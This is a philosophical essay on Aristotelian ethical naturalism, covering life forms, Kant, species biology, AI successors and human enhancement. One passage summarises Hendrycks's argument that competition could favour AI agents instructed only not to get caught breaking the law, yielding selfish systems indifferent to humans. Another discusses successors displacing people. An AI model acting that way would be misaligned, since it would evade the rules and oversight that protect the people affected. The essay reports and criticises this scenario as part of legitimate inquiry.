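Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, asks how a naturalist can tell whom her norms bind. He begins with mutants, such as the first meerkat to give alarm calls. That animal was odd for a meerkat, but the same trait is good in meerkats now, and it seems wrong to call the first one defective. A naturalist can answer that a life form is a concept we bring to our observations and can revise.

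Some imagined aliens, such as elves and Wookiees, reason much as we do. If the naturalist says that any creature with practical reason has the same norms as we have, Woodcock thinks she has adopted Kant's ethics and no longer needs her account of species. She should say instead that each species has its own norms, and that the norms of creatures who live rather like us would probably overlap with ours.

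Woodcock accepts both replies, but his third case is meant to show that they don't fit together. Francis Dolarhyde, in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), is a murderer who believes that he is turning into a creature from a painting by William Blake, and that his victims are no more to him than slugs. He claims that he isn't human, not that humans may murder. The naturalist could point to his genes and anatomy, but she has already said that biological facts don't determine a life form. She could point to his ability to reason, but that is Kant's answer. Woodcock asks what stops Dolarhyde from creating a new life form if we partly create our own. He adds a less violent example, a habitual liar who regards herself as a typical "shmuman".

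Thompson gives a good answer to this in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* On his account, an individual has a life form through its place in a line of reproduction. Dolarhyde is therefore human because his parents were, whatever he thinks. A naturalist can hold that descent determines which form a person has and still deny that statistics determine what is good in that form. This seems to answer the cases of Dolarhyde and the shmuman. It would help less with a child of human parents who really was the first of a new kind, since descent doesn't determine when a new kind has begun. It also concedes Woodcock's claim that human norms don't bind aliens at all.

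### Gangsters and strangers

Levy raises a problem about people who are undoubtedly members of the species. Like Lenman in his smallpox example, he starts by saying that natural goodness alone gives no one a reason to do anything, so Foot has to limit the goodness that matters to goodness of the human will. As Levy reconstructs her view, something is a real reason for us if there is a true natural-historical judgement that human beings recognise it as a reason, and recognising it has a function in human life.

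Levy then asks whether there is one human way of life for such judgements to describe. A drone bee is not defective for lacking the stinger that worker bees have. Coyotes in Yellowstone had to change their habits when wolves came back, while others live on what people throw away in Los Angeles. Levy thinks human beings are at least as adaptable. Some have long lived successfully by organised crime. They prey on other people and recognise reasons to do so, which benefits them much as killing cubs benefits a male lion. Levy concludes that, by Foot's standard, a vicious gangster who is good at crime has the virtues of his niche. Some niches would also require less of the virtues that Foot thinks everybody needs. Levy says a clerk needs little more courage than it takes to leave the house and order breakfast.

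Foot can say that the gangster is like the wolf that eats without hunting. He lives off people who work and keep their word, and a way of life that depends on other members of the species not sharing it is a poor candidate for the species' way of life. Levy expects the reply that communities would be better off without gangs. He answers that this sounds utilitarian, and that lions would also be better off if males spared the cubs. The comparison is awkward for Foot, since she wouldn't call male lions that kill cubs defective. To treat gangsters differently, she has to say that human beings, unlike lions, can ask whether their way of living is a good one. But then her case against the gangsters rests on their ability to reason, which on Kant's view any rational being has.

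Christopher Gowans raises a related objection about strangers. Most people today believe that every human being has moral worth and deserves serious consideration, and Foot and Hursthouse describe a virtuous person who acts as if this were true. Gowans argues that the natural ends they appeal to support charity only towards a limited number of people. The members of a fishing village could look after one another, raise healthy children and enjoy their lives, but leave shipwrecked foreigners to drown, with little harm to any of the four ends. On the lenient wording of Hursthouse's criterion, a charity that included the foreigners would also be a virtue, because it wouldn't work against the ends. But the criterion doesn't imply that the villagers' narrower charity is a fault.

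This is less damaging if, as Settegast thinks, the ends only help to explain reasons people already have, since someone who has grown up well needs no criterion to see that she should launch a boat. But the villagers also think they have grown up well. A Kantian can tell them directly that the foreigner is an end in himself, just as they are.

Kantians have more trouble than naturalists with a drowning baby, who can't yet act for reasons. Naturalists have no trouble because the baby belongs to a kind whose members normally come to reason. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard takes up the related objection that if we value ourselves for our capacity for rational choice, then other animals have only the value we confer on them. Kant accepted this conclusion, but Korsgaard rejects it, and in her later work she argues that all sentient creatures are ends in themselves.

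### Why should the human standard govern me?

Suppose a woman reads in a book about our species that human beings eat both plants and animals. She believes it and goes on refusing meat. Then she reads that human beings keep their promises because they need to be able to rely on one another. Why can't she believe that too and still break her promises? Like McDowell's reasoning wolf, she can treat what is true of her species as one more fact to take into account. This question of authority is harder than Dolarhyde's, because she admits that she is human.

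Part of the answer is that her diet is not a fair comparison. Foot's standard is what human beings need. A healthy vegetarian gets what people need from food, whereas someone whom nobody can trust lacks something human beings need. But the woman can still ask why she should care about being defective in that way, particularly when her friends will never find out.

Another reply, which McDowell's followers would give, is that no standpoint is neutral, so she can't expect a reason that relies on nothing she learned growing up. Nobody could give her such a reason for looking after her own health either. This seems right, but the gangster could reassure himself in the same way. He too reasons from his upbringing, and telling him that no standpoint is neutral won't show him that his is wrong.

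The most ambitious reply is that practical reason is itself part of the human form. Someone who asks why she should live as humans do can question her diet without relying on it, but she needs her capacity to weigh reasons even to ask the question, so she isn't really judging the human form from outside. This works for whatever she has to accept in order to deliberate at all, such as that she shouldn't choose means she knows will fail. It would work for promises only if taking them seriously were part of good reasoning in the same way, which is exactly what she doubts. A Martian who asked why it should live as Martians do couldn't step outside its own reasoning either. So the reply may show only that she can't escape reason, which is what Kant would say, and not that she can't escape specifically human reason.

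Woodcock thinks Kantians are better placed here. It makes sense to ask for a reason to be a good human being, but someone who asks for a reason to be a rational agent is already acting as one. He notes that critics such as David Enoch reply that being unable to leave an activity doesn't give its rules authority. Someone forced to play chess all his life might still see no reason to win. Enoch's reply is fair, and it leaves the Kantian with a question much like the naturalist's.

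The two positions are more alike than they look. In *A reply to Carol Voeller and Rachel Cohon*, Korsgaard discusses Voeller's suggestion that for Kant the moral law makes rational agents what they are, much as a thing's form does for Aristotle. On this reading Kant also judges individuals by their kind, and the positions differ over which kind matters. The larger kind, rational agents, gives a more secure answer to the woman who asks why she should obey, because she can hardly doubt that she belongs to it. But its standard is less specific. Being a rational agent settles that she needs reasons, but it is much less clear that it settles which ones.

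### Wronging someone of another kind

Thompson's essay approaches the disagreement through the fact that duties of justice are owed to someone. It would be wrong to kill a woman called Sylvia to take her place on a law school waiting list, to save five patients with her organs, or even to stop a tyrant from murdering several other people. You have a duty *to Sylvia*, and if you break it you wrong *her*. Thompson calls judgements like this bipolar, because they connect two agents like the poles of a battery. He contrasts them with rules that concern only the person who acts. In a lawsuit the plaintiff complains that the defendant has wronged him, but a criminal law can protect rare birds and old buildings even though nobody has a duty to a building.

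Thompson thinks that a relation of this sort can exist only between beings who can normally grasp it from both parties' positions. They must also grasp the same relation, not two that happen to match. He imagines two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who have never met but by coincidence have exactly the same language and law of contract. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet on a mountain pass, go through the usual formalities, shake hands, and go home believing they have made a contract. Thompson says they haven't, because the Lombard has in mind a contract under Lombard law and the Schlombard one under Schlombard law, and no law covers both men.

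He then uses this condition to test three accounts of what makes justice possible. If justice is a custom, as Hume thought, it applies only between people who share the custom. People who felt great sympathy for a foreign nation could then kill a few of its stubborn members to bring the rest a better way of life, without wronging those they killed. Thompson can't accept that, and few people would. If justice belongs to the human life form, it applies between all human beings. When Stalin had the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine shot, he wronged every one of them, whatever Soviet customs or laws were at the time. But this account leaves out Martians, at least at first.

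Kant's account includes rational beings of other species, but Thompson thinks this raises a serious difficulty. Human beings and Martians would have acquired their ideas of right separately, so any match between them would be a coincidence, as with the two peoples in the Alps. Kant could avoid this because he believed that the same law of reason operates in every reasoner in the universe, even where something impedes it. Thompson's only objection to this belief is what he calls "a mild naturalism". He objects more sharply to modern Kantians, who keep Kant's ethics but drop his metaphysics. On their view, each agent obeys a separate law with the same content, and Thompson's condition implies that such agents can't wrong one another. He doesn't claim to have solved the puzzle, and says that each account faces what feels like a decisive objection.

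The condition may be too strict. It is convincing for contracts, which depend on a particular body of law, but less so for killing. If a Martian who fully understood what it is to wrong somebody killed a man begging for his life, it would be strange to drop the accusation just because the Martian's ideas had a separate origin. Mathematicians on two planets could both discover that seven is prime, and nobody would attribute their agreement to chance. A Kantian can say that justice is like this. The naturalist will reasonably ask what truths about justice are about, if not how some kind of creature lives.

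### Justice between kinds, temperance within them

Thompson himself suggests some middle ground. He says that virtues other than justice, which might include compassion, could protect Martians from us when we first met. He also allows that creatures of different forms might come to share a practice, which could then bind them to one another. For example, in his picture of the Roman Empire, Romans, Greeks and Jews each had a traditional law that was closed to outsiders, but a common law for the whole empire let any of them make contracts with the others.

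This suggests dividing the virtues. Temperance would stay tied to a creature's own appetites, but justice concerns what separate agents owe one another, and they may owe it even if they share no appetites. What justice requires in detail would still vary with the creature. Waking a human prisoner every hour is torture, but the same treatment would not harm a being that never slept. Kant leaves room for this, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes his moral system as the application of one basic principle to human persons. Korsgaard (2011), in *Natural goodness, rightness, and the intersubjectivity of reason*, treats the Aristotelian notion of goodness as providing the material that reason endorses. So what counts as an injury to a creature might depend on its life form, though the rule against injuring it for one's own convenience would not.

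Defenders of this view have to explain why justice should bind a being that doesn't need it. If justice is good in people because they depend on one another, a self-sufficient Martian seems free to ignore it. Anyone who thinks the Martian is bound from the start has to accept at least part of Kant's argument. Otherwise, justice applies between different kinds of beings only after they have built up a practice together.

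Artificial successors are better placed than Martians to meet Thompson's condition. AI systems learned to use words like "promise" and "right" from an enormous amount of human writing. Whether they understand these words is in dispute, but if they do, their agreement with us has a common source, unlike the coincidental agreement in the Alps. An AI system might then be able to wrong a human being even though a twin human from another planet could not. That result is odd, though perhaps no odder than excluding the twins.

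A machine could be trained never to harm people without taking part in a practice of justice. It might obey the rule as a builder obeys an order not to disturb nesting birds. If it broke the rule, it would have done something forbidden, but it might have no idea that it owed anything to the person it hurt. To take part in the practice, it would have to recognise that person's claim against it and be able to make claims of its own. Even if some machines did take part, later machines that had learned mostly from other machines might not.

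### Moral betters, and what they may do

If the universal view is right, successionists can meaningfully call our successors "better". Machines that kept their word when people would have broken theirs, and didn't take bribes or hold grudges, would be better by a standard that applies to both machines and people. They might also be our equals in that they could be wronged. If so, people who built such machines and kept them as slaves would be committing the same wrong as other slave owners, and it would be no excuse that the slaves weren't human. Page's complaint about speciesism is strongest on this view.

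Having the virtues would not entitle AI successors to take our place, just as honest people have no right to the houses of dishonest ones. On Kant's view, every rational being is an end in itself, and nobody may remove it to make room for a more impressive one. If successors drove people off the land they lived on, they would wrong each of those people, and being wise and truthful in other respects would only make the wrong harder to excuse.

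A universal morality also need not include the idea of an impersonally better world, on which Shiller's argument depends. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, argues that whatever is good is good for someone, and that goodness is a relation and not a property. Her 2011 paper reviews objections to adding up goods across individuals that arise from the same idea. Korsgaard can therefore reject the argument from a larger total of bliss as firmly as Geach does, while holding that justice binds everyone who can reason. The universality of morality is not enough to support an impartial preference for the successors' world.

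Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* quotes Kant's story of man first telling the sheep that nature had given it its pelt for his use, not its own, and ceasing to regard it as a fellow creature. A much cleverer successor might come to see us, our land and our power stations in the same way. Kant would reply that a being's standing depends on whether it can reason, not on how well, so greater intelligence would not entitle machines to treat us as man treated the sheep. Korsgaard's reply is safer for us because, on her later view, even sheep are not merely means to others' ends.

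The universal view offers much less to people who want humanity to continue for its own sake. If everyone freely chose to have no more children and left the Earth to machines, a Kantian would probably agree with the silent reading that this wronged nobody. He might regret the end of the human species, but rational beings would still exist, and Kant's law was never meant to favour humans over other creatures who can reason.

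## Whether biology supports the idea of a life form

The standard that Foot and Thompson describe is less secure than Kant's moral law, which would hold whatever biologists discovered about *Homo sapiens*. Their standard requires that there be such a thing as the human life form, and many philosophers of biology think Darwin's theory rules this out.

### Fish that lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra is a small freshwater fish. River tetras can see, but several cave populations lost their eyes over many generations, and the two kinds can still interbreed. A tetra born without eyes would struggle in a river, whereas cave tetras do well without them. Foot could say that blindness is a defect in the river fish but not in the cave fish, provided that the cave fish have a life form of their own, though nobody could say in which generation they acquired it.

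Biologists since Darwin have generally treated species as lineages, which are sequences of populations linked as ancestors and descendants. According to *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?*, they have proposed more than two dozen definitions of a species, which differ over such things as whether its members must be reproductively isolated or share an ecological niche. The biologist Kevin de Queiroz showed that these definitions share the idea that a species is a separately evolving lineage. Most philosophers of biology infer that an animal belongs to its species because of its ancestry, whatever its genes or body are like. On this view, a puppy with a strange mutation is a dog because its parents were dogs.

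The main dissenter is Michael Devitt, who thinks that every species has an essence that is partly intrinsic and probably genetic. Biologists explain why an animal has a hump by saying that it is an Arabian camel, and he doubts that this would explain anything if being a camel were only a matter of ancestry. Most of his colleagues disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an essential trait would have to occur in every member of a species for as long as the species lasted, and in no other species at any time. This is possible, but current theory makes it unlikely. David Hull also argued that essences need sharp boundaries between kinds, but species usually form too gradually to have them.

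None of this refutes Thompson by itself. He agrees that descent makes someone human, and he never meant "the bobcat has four legs" to describe every bobcat. But every member of a lineage belongs to it equally, so ancestry can't make one a better specimen than another. If ancestry is all that unites a species, the standard for judging its members has to come from somewhere else.

### What traits are for

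Biological function is one possible source of support. On a common account in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is whatever it did in earlier generations that helped it spread. A heart that doesn't pump is then malfunctioning, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. This gives a standard without Aristotelian forms, but traits can spread because they help some animals reproduce at the expense of others.

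Chimpanzees, for example, sometimes kill infants. Primatologists tested several explanations against 24 years of records from one population in Uganda's Budongo Forest. If the killers had been after meat, they would probably have eaten their victims completely. The records better supported the idea that killing an infant lets the mother breed again sooner, as it does among lions. Suppose some men had inherited a tendency to harm their stepchildren for the same reason. On this account of function, their cruelty would be doing what selection had favoured it for, and a gentle stepfather would be malfunctioning, yet hardly anyone would call him a worse human being.

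Selection can also maintain several ways of living within one species. The marine isopod *Paracerceis sculpta*, a relative of the woodlouse, has three kinds of male. Large males guard groups of females inside sponges, medium-sized ones get in by resembling females, and tiny ones slip past the guards. A naturalist can describe all three but can't single out one as the way the male lives. Andreou objects that Foot's case for calling immorality a natural defect ignores possibilities that nature leaves open. One such possibility, by analogy with the isopods, is that some people are cooperators by nature and others are cheats. Cheating might then be no more a defect in the cheats than smallness is in the tiny male isopods.

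The philosopher of science Tim Lewens concludes that the only biologically respectable notion of human nature covers all the reliable dispositions of the species, including cruelty as well as kindness. Such a permissive notion can't guide anyone, including people deciding whether to enhance themselves. Machery (2012) agrees that the traditional notion has failed, but wants to replace it with one informed by genetics and evolutionary biology. That notion could still describe what people tend to be like without implying that they ought to be that way.

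Critics therefore argue that Foot's followers must either adopt a scientific account of human nature or admit that their own account isn't naturalistic. If they adopt the scientific account, the virtues may turn out to be whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce.

### Hursthouse on human nature

Foot avoided the first option by distinguishing her use of "function" from the evolutionary one. She wrote that to call a feature an adaptation is to place it in the history of a species, whereas its function is its place in the life of the individuals that belong to the species at a certain time. So eyes have a function in river tetras because of what they do for those fish now. The chimpanzees remain a problem, since killing infants may play a part in how males reproduce now. Foot can accept this about chimpanzees, but for human beings she again has to rely on reason.

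Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, suggests that the two accounts can both be true. An organism may belong to a biological kind whose function is to spread genes, and also to a species in Foot's sense, whose function, in the case of animals, is survival and reproduction. We then need a reason to judge it as a member of one rather than the other. Land thinks that Foot can justify her choice, but doubts that we could know enough about the human kind to use it. A deer that escapes wolves by camouflage instead of running survives, but not in the way that deer do, so its colouring helps it only by accident. We can watch deer to find out how they usually escape, but human good includes more than survival and reproduction, so it is unclear even what a human trait should contribute to.

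In *Human Nature and Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse (2012) considers four objections based on evolution and argues that they all fail. According to two of them, biologists have discredited the concept of human nature on which virtue ethics depends. Her notes refer to a standard distinction in biology between polymorphic traits, which vary among normal members of a species, and monomorphic traits, such as the number of legs in human beings, which take the same form in every normal individual. So biologists can say what is normal for a species without claiming that all its members have it, or that the species has a fixed essence. This works well for legs, but Andreou would question whether honesty is monomorphic in human beings.

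The other two objections are about facts. Bernard Williams suspected that evolution had left human beings in something of a mess, and that no way of life was likely to satisfy them completely. This suspicion threatens Hursthouse's ethics, which assumes that people can harmonise the four ends and live well. Hursthouse answers that such doubts seriously challenge ethical thought in general, not her view in particular. This seems only partly right, because a Kantian could say that people must keep their promises even if no life will ever satisfy them, whereas Hursthouse connects being good with living well. *Cosmic Outlooks and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* (2015) also finds her response insufficient, and recommends looking more deeply at how human beings evaluate their lives from within.

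Hursthouse mainly replies, much as she did to Hooker, that Foot never tried to derive ethics from biology. On this view, awkward discoveries about our evolution cannot undermine the virtues, but we also cannot use discoveries about wolves or tomato plants to show that a successionist ought to care whether the human species continues.

### What biologists already assume

Thompson would say that the critics themselves rely on the idea of a life form. When an amoeba divides, it is reproducing, but when a cell in a horse's skin divides, the horse is growing or repairing itself. The chemistry could be much the same in both cases, so we have to know something about how amoebas and horses live to tell which is happening.

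In Thompson's story, a diver might recognise certain parts of a jellyfish as its reproductive organs although it has never reproduced and, if she dissects it, never will. Nothing in its own history connects these parts with reproduction, but she knows what they are because of how others of its kind live. Thompson thinks the diver can't even say how much the animal weighs without supposing that its tentacles are part of it, not parasites.

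Lewens, in *Species natures* (2020), accepts for the sake of argument that we can't describe living things without life forms, but denies that life forms are therefore real. He imagines an embryologist studying a great variety of embryos, many of which stop developing early. She can't explain every outcome, so she treats some as the proper end of development and studies the rest by comparison. This standard helps her organise her work, but it might be like a constellation, which helps sailors navigate although its stars may be nowhere near one another. Lewens also draws on psychological research into folk essentialism, the tendency to think that each kind of living thing has a hidden inner nature. If people think this way, life forms would seem obvious to us whether or not they existed.

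A follower of Thompson can answer that the embryologist never observes unsorted variety, because to recognise something as an egg or an embryo is already to place it in the life of some kind of creature. If life forms are projections, then so are eggs and hearts, and perhaps also the organisms to which Lewens says life forms are applied. This is a good answer, but it establishes only that life forms are about as real as organisms, not what belongs to any particular form.

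Lewens also objects that two naturalists could agree about everything chimpanzees have done and still disagree about whether killing infants is characteristic of them or a widespread defect. Counting cases can't decide the matter, because natural-historical judgments aren't statistics, and on Foot's view evolutionary origins can't decide it either. Lewens similarly asks whether "the human being" lives to 60 or to 110. In some cases a natural history can include a range, and in others further observation helps, as it did in Uganda.

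Observation would probably do little to settle whether human beings characteristically care about the people who will live after them. Researchers would find some people who care a great deal and others who hardly care at all, and would still have to decide which were defective. Thompson could appeal to what we know about the human form from within, but a biologist could not check that knowledge.

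### From oaks to people

Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, tries to show what connects moral judgements to judgements about plants and animals if scientific method doesn't. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Non-human life forms are part of nature.
2. Judgements of natural goodness in plants and animals rest on the nature of their life forms, so these judgements are natural too.
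3. Judgements of natural goodness in human beings are of the same kind, so they are also natural.
4. Moral judgements are judgements of natural goodness in human beings, so moral judgements are natural.

"Natural" here means roughly that moral truths are no more mysterious than truths about oak trees. It doesn't mean that scientists could discover them by experiment. We can be sure that an oak is part of nature without first settling how people come to know about oaks.

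Moosavi considers two main objections. The first is that judgements of natural goodness misdescribe living things, so the second step fails. Moosavi answers with Thompson's argument but admits that philosophers still dispute whether it succeeds. The second objection is that selfishness or hatred of foreigners might be characteristic of humans. The usual answer is that humans characteristically live by reasons, so a trait that conflicts with good reasoning can't be naturally good in humans.

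This answer may undermine the third step, because it seems to make rational agency the standard for judging people, as Kant does, which would make the comparison with oaks irrelevant. Moosavi replies that practical reason is a power of our species, like sight or memory, so reasoning well depends on our form of life, just as seeing well does. She concedes that this account is underdeveloped, and that good eyesight doesn't give people reasons in the way that good reasoning does.

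She also accepts that the view on its own doesn't support the traditional virtues over any others, so someone could accept all four steps and be no closer to knowing whether human beings should let AI replace them. As Foot's followers do more to protect the idea of a life form from biological objections, they can settle fewer questions by pointing to a fact about our species.

### The next step in evolution

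Some people who welcome artificial successors call them the next step in evolution. The phrase suggests that replacement would be both natural and an improvement, as if each step in evolution were better than the last.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, agrees that natural selection could shape AI, but he expects the results to be bad. Selection can happen without DNA, as long as things vary, pass on their features, and differ in how well they spread. Companies already adapt AI systems for different jobs, and they are likely to copy the designs that do best. He imagines that some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others only tell them not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the looser rule have more options, so he thinks they will generally do better and spread. Selection among AI systems could also be fast, because a new generation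 might take minutes rather than decades. He concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

Hendrycks calls his scenario speculative, and it depends on what customers want. If they preferred trustworthy agents and could recognise them, selection might favour trustworthiness, much as breeders have produced gentle dogs. He recommends measures to counter these pressures, such as designing AI systems' motives carefully and building institutions that encourage cooperation. These measures would be pointless if the result were inevitable, as Sutton thinks succession is. But a successionist who appeals to evolution must accept whatever it produces, and it may well produce successors that nobody would call worthy.

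One part of Hendrycks's paper is headed "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species". Selection favours whatever spreads, and things can spread without being better in any other way. Tapeworms are very successful, but they have lost the guts their distant ancestors had, because they absorb food that their hosts have digested. The eyeless tetras replaced sighted fish in the caves, but it would be odd to call that progress or decline.

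If a species is a lineage, replacement means that one lineage ends and another spreads. Biologists can say which left more descendants, but they have no other measure by which the survivor is better. Foot's account lets us judge an animal by the standards of its own kind, but it doesn't rank one kind above another either. Rats still live on Mauritius, where the dodo died out, but a healthy rat isn't an improved dodo. Likewise, artificial successors would not be improved human beings.

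Hanson's claim that AI systems are our descendants doesn't supply the missing comparison. Biologists who define a species as a lineage mean a sequence of populations, and no population of human beings gives birth to AI systems. Even if we accept Hanson's wider definition, descent doesn't make a creature, such as a tapeworm, better than its ancestors.

A successionist could reply that evolution has sometimes produced more intelligent creatures from less intelligent ones, and that AI would continue the trend. Brains have grown in some lineages, including ours, although bacteria have survived without them for billions of years. But this reply relies on the value of intelligence, and the successors' place in evolution gives it no further support. The successionist would still need to explain why a world with more intelligence is better.

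Saying that succession would be natural doesn't help either. If building AI counts as part of evolution because evolved creatures do it, then refusing to build it does too.

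## Enhancing human beings

Unlike natural selection, people who alter their own bodies have an aim, which is usually to make themselves better. Transhumanists go further and want to use technology to turn human nature into something better. Goldin (2026) points out in *Human Nature and the Transhuman* that they want more than permission from governments. They recommend the change as good, so much depends on what they mean by "good". If Foot is right, to call something good is still to call it good as a thing of some kind. A drug might make a woman a better runner or even a better human being, but if it turned her into some other kind of creature, it would be hard to say what she was better as.

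### Repairing, extending and changing

Technology could change people in three ways while they remain living organisms. It could repair a defect by giving someone something that belongs to human life, as cataract surgery does. It could extend a capacity within the human form, so that someone can do more but still lives in a recognisably human way. Or it could change the form itself, so that the natural history of human beings no longer describes how the altered people live.

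| Case | Length of life | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a defect | Curing a heart disease that would kill someone at 40 | Treating a brain injury that causes fits of rage |
| Extending a capacity | Keeping most people healthy until 110 | Helping a short-tempered person to stay calm |
| Changing the form | Letting people live for 500 years | Removing the ability to feel anger |

Foot's account handles repair easily. A species' natural history doesn't depend on what is true of most of its members, so a drug that restored hearing would be a repair even if pollution had made nearly everyone deaf.

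The same technology can fall under more than one heading. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* (2024) gives the example of Adderall, which helps people with attention deficits focus and lets other people focus unusually hard. Another of its examples is a hypothetical brain implant that raises someone's IQ, but only to a level that human geniuses have already reached. The implant would greatly change that person without adding anything new to human life.

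The boundary between extending a capacity and changing the form is much harder to draw. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose view Goldin discusses, accepts "moderate" enhancement, which keeps abilities close to what is now possible for humans, and rejects "radical" enhancement, which goes far beyond it. His test is whether the change would lead people to reject what they used to value. He compares such a change to being replaced by the emotionless "pod people" of the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Goldin objects that growing up and religious conversion also change what people value. Agar replies that children know they will outgrow their toys and welcome it, but Goldin doubts that an atheist would welcome the news that he is about to find God.

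Thompson's natural histories can help Agar here. Growing up is part of human life, as leaving the water is part of a frog's, and people characteristically change their minds about important things. Becoming a pod person is not part of any human life. In *Transcending Our Biology*, Kirkham (2013) distinguishes activities that only human beings engage in from features of how human beings do everything. As far as we know, only people light fires, but someone who never lit one could still live a human life. Acting for reasons, however, is a feature of nearly everything people do. A change is more likely to alter the human life form if it affects features of this second sort. Many cases remain unclear, and Lewens, who doubts that any notion of human nature can guide such decisions, would say that we invented the line ourselves.

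### No standard above both forms

Suppose that parents alter their children before birth so that the children live for 500 years, and that this does change the form. An ordinary woman of 85 who walks slowly and tires easily is simply old, and people slow down in old age. A long-lived woman of 85 in the same condition is still near the beginning of her adult life, so her weakness is a defect, as it would be in an ordinary woman of 30.

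Now suppose that both are as healthy as is normal for their kinds at that age. The long-lived woman is stronger and has more years ahead of her, and we can measure these differences. But we can't infer that she is the better human being, because the human standard no longer applies to her. Nor can we infer that hers is the better kind, just as a rat's good health doesn't show that rats are a better kind than dodos.

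The change may not be good even for those who undergo it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether we wish our friends the greatest of all goods, such as becoming gods, and answers that we wish them good things as human beings. Lott similarly treats what is good for an elk as dependent on elk life. A human being would have reason to want 20 more healthy years, but it is less clear that she could have the same sort of reason to want what is good for a creature she has not yet become.

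Although the human standard can't rank the new form above or below the old one, we can still use it to judge the people who decide to make the change, because they are human. Kirkham suggests that we can best understand people who say a technology vexes nature as objecting to its users' motives, such as excessive pride. A couple who alter their daughter because they can't bear to have an ordinary child are vain, however her life turns out. Another couple, who have watched several relatives die young, may choose the same procedure to spare their daughter an early death, and theirs is a different human choice.

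The result also matters, since careful parents will ask whether their daughter will live well. They can answer in part, because long-lived people would presumably still suffer from pain, hunger and loneliness. Where the two life forms differ, the parents would be guessing at a good they have never experienced. They have more reason for caution than parents usually do, because they can't correct their guesses by remembering their own childhood.

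Thompson's claim that descent determines a person's life form complicates this. The first long-lived children would have human parents, so by descent they would be human. If almost everyone later had such children, a naturalist might revise the description of human life, as Runge thinks naturalists would have to do if the wrens began to fly. People who refused the change and died at 85 would then seem defective. Foot's followers could avoid this by treating the two groups as having separate life forms, like the river tetras and the cave tetras. But then a popular enhancement could split humanity into two life forms without anyone intending it.

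### Virtues that depend on limits

*Moral Enhancement and the Human Condition*, a 2018 chapter, reads natural goodness restrictively. Goodness is relative to a life form, so removing the conditions under which human virtues make sense does not make better human beings. For example, if Foot is right about why people need courage, people in a world without danger wouldn't be braver than we are.

This counts against one of the main hopes for moral enhancement, the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to improve people's moral dispositions. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* reports that supporters of moral enhancement think it may be the best way to slow climate change or end racial conflict. They could accept everything in the restrictive reading and still want fewer wars, whether or not the peaceful people who result are any more virtuous. A benevolent person wants fewer wars too.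 So the reading shows only that people can't claim to have become better by taking such a drug, not that nobody should take it.

Martha Nussbaum gives the best-known argument that human excellence depends on limits. Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, sets out Nussbaum's version of an argument she finds in the Roman poet Lucretius, that a life, like a banquet, needs an ending to be what it is. Nussbaum thinks courage is a way of acting in the face of death. Like Foot, she connects moderation with appetites that can kill, and adds that justice and generosity concern resources such as food that people need to stay alive. She argues that if children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, human relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods. She also thinks people devote themselves to their projects partly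 because they know they can't repeat them forever.

Fischer doubts that so much would be lost. An immortal could still show courage by risking terrible pain, disfigurement or separation from the people she loved. Children who couldn't die would still need protection from injury, and a failed marriage would still hurt, perhaps for a very long time. He jokes that immortal philosophers would still find it hard to publish in a leading journal, and might be humiliated to have managed it only once in all that time.

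Nussbaum's earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*, already allowed for part of this reply. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her as saying there is no courage "without the risk of death or of serious damage". On that wording, courage needs vulnerability, and mortality is only one kind. Fischer's point about marriage also supports this, since his immortals can still be hurt. He shows that people could lose one limit and keep most of the virtues, as long as other limits remained.

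If people lived for 500 years, nearly all of these features of human life would remain. People would still die, drink could still ruin them, and their children would still need parents. They might need more courage than we do, because someone who risked her life at 50 would be risking 450 more years. The larger change would be in the balance between generations. In a steady population where everyone lived to exactly 80, about 23 per cent of people would be under 18, compared with fewer than 4 per cent if everyone lived to 500. To keep the population the same size, people would have to have less than a sixth as many children each year. Most adults would then spend nearly all their lives without a child in the house, and much of what Foot found good in family life would become rare.

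Nussbaum herself calls prolonging life "a very good thing", in a 2008 essay that Goldin quotes, until it is nothing like a human life or a person of sound mind freely chooses to end it. This is compatible with her argument about immortality, since a longer life is still finite, but the argument therefore gives much less support to a ban on life extension than opponents of longer lives might hope.

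The restrictive reading is more plausible for a drug that removes anger. For Aristotle, a good-tempered person gets angry for the right reasons, with the right people and for the right length of time. Someone who can't feel anger isn't good-tempered on this account, any more than a man without appetites is temperate. She may also miss things that anger would have made her notice, such as a colleague humiliating a trainee for months.

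A Stoic would disagree, because the Stoics thought that people should aim to be free of anger. If anyone has achieved this by years of reflection, they presumably remained human, so it might seem odd to say that a drug with the same result changes the human form. But the Stoics thought that anger rests on a mistaken judgement that some injury really matters, and a Stoic gets rid of the anger by giving up the judgement. The drug removes only the feeling. A woman who took it could still believe that the trainee was suffering a serious wrong, and not mind.

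### Eberl's more permissive view

Jason Eberl, who works in the tradition of the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, starts from a similar view of human nature but accepts much more enhancement. According to *Transhumanism within the Natural Law*, he accepts many cognitive and physical enhancements, with caveats, because good health and a better ability to pursue the truth plainly help people to flourish. He is doubtful about emotive and moral enhancements because they may interfere with a person's ability to direct her own life.

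Eberl allows a moral enhancement only if it brings someone's will into line with her second-order desires, her desires about what to desire. His example is a mother who often loses patience and wants to change. When her child provokes her, she can leave the room and count to ten, or take a hypothetical pill that calms her for the moment. Eberl thinks she deserves some credit either way, since she chooses to act. But he worries that the pill may not produce a lasting change of character, and that she may take it at the wrong time.

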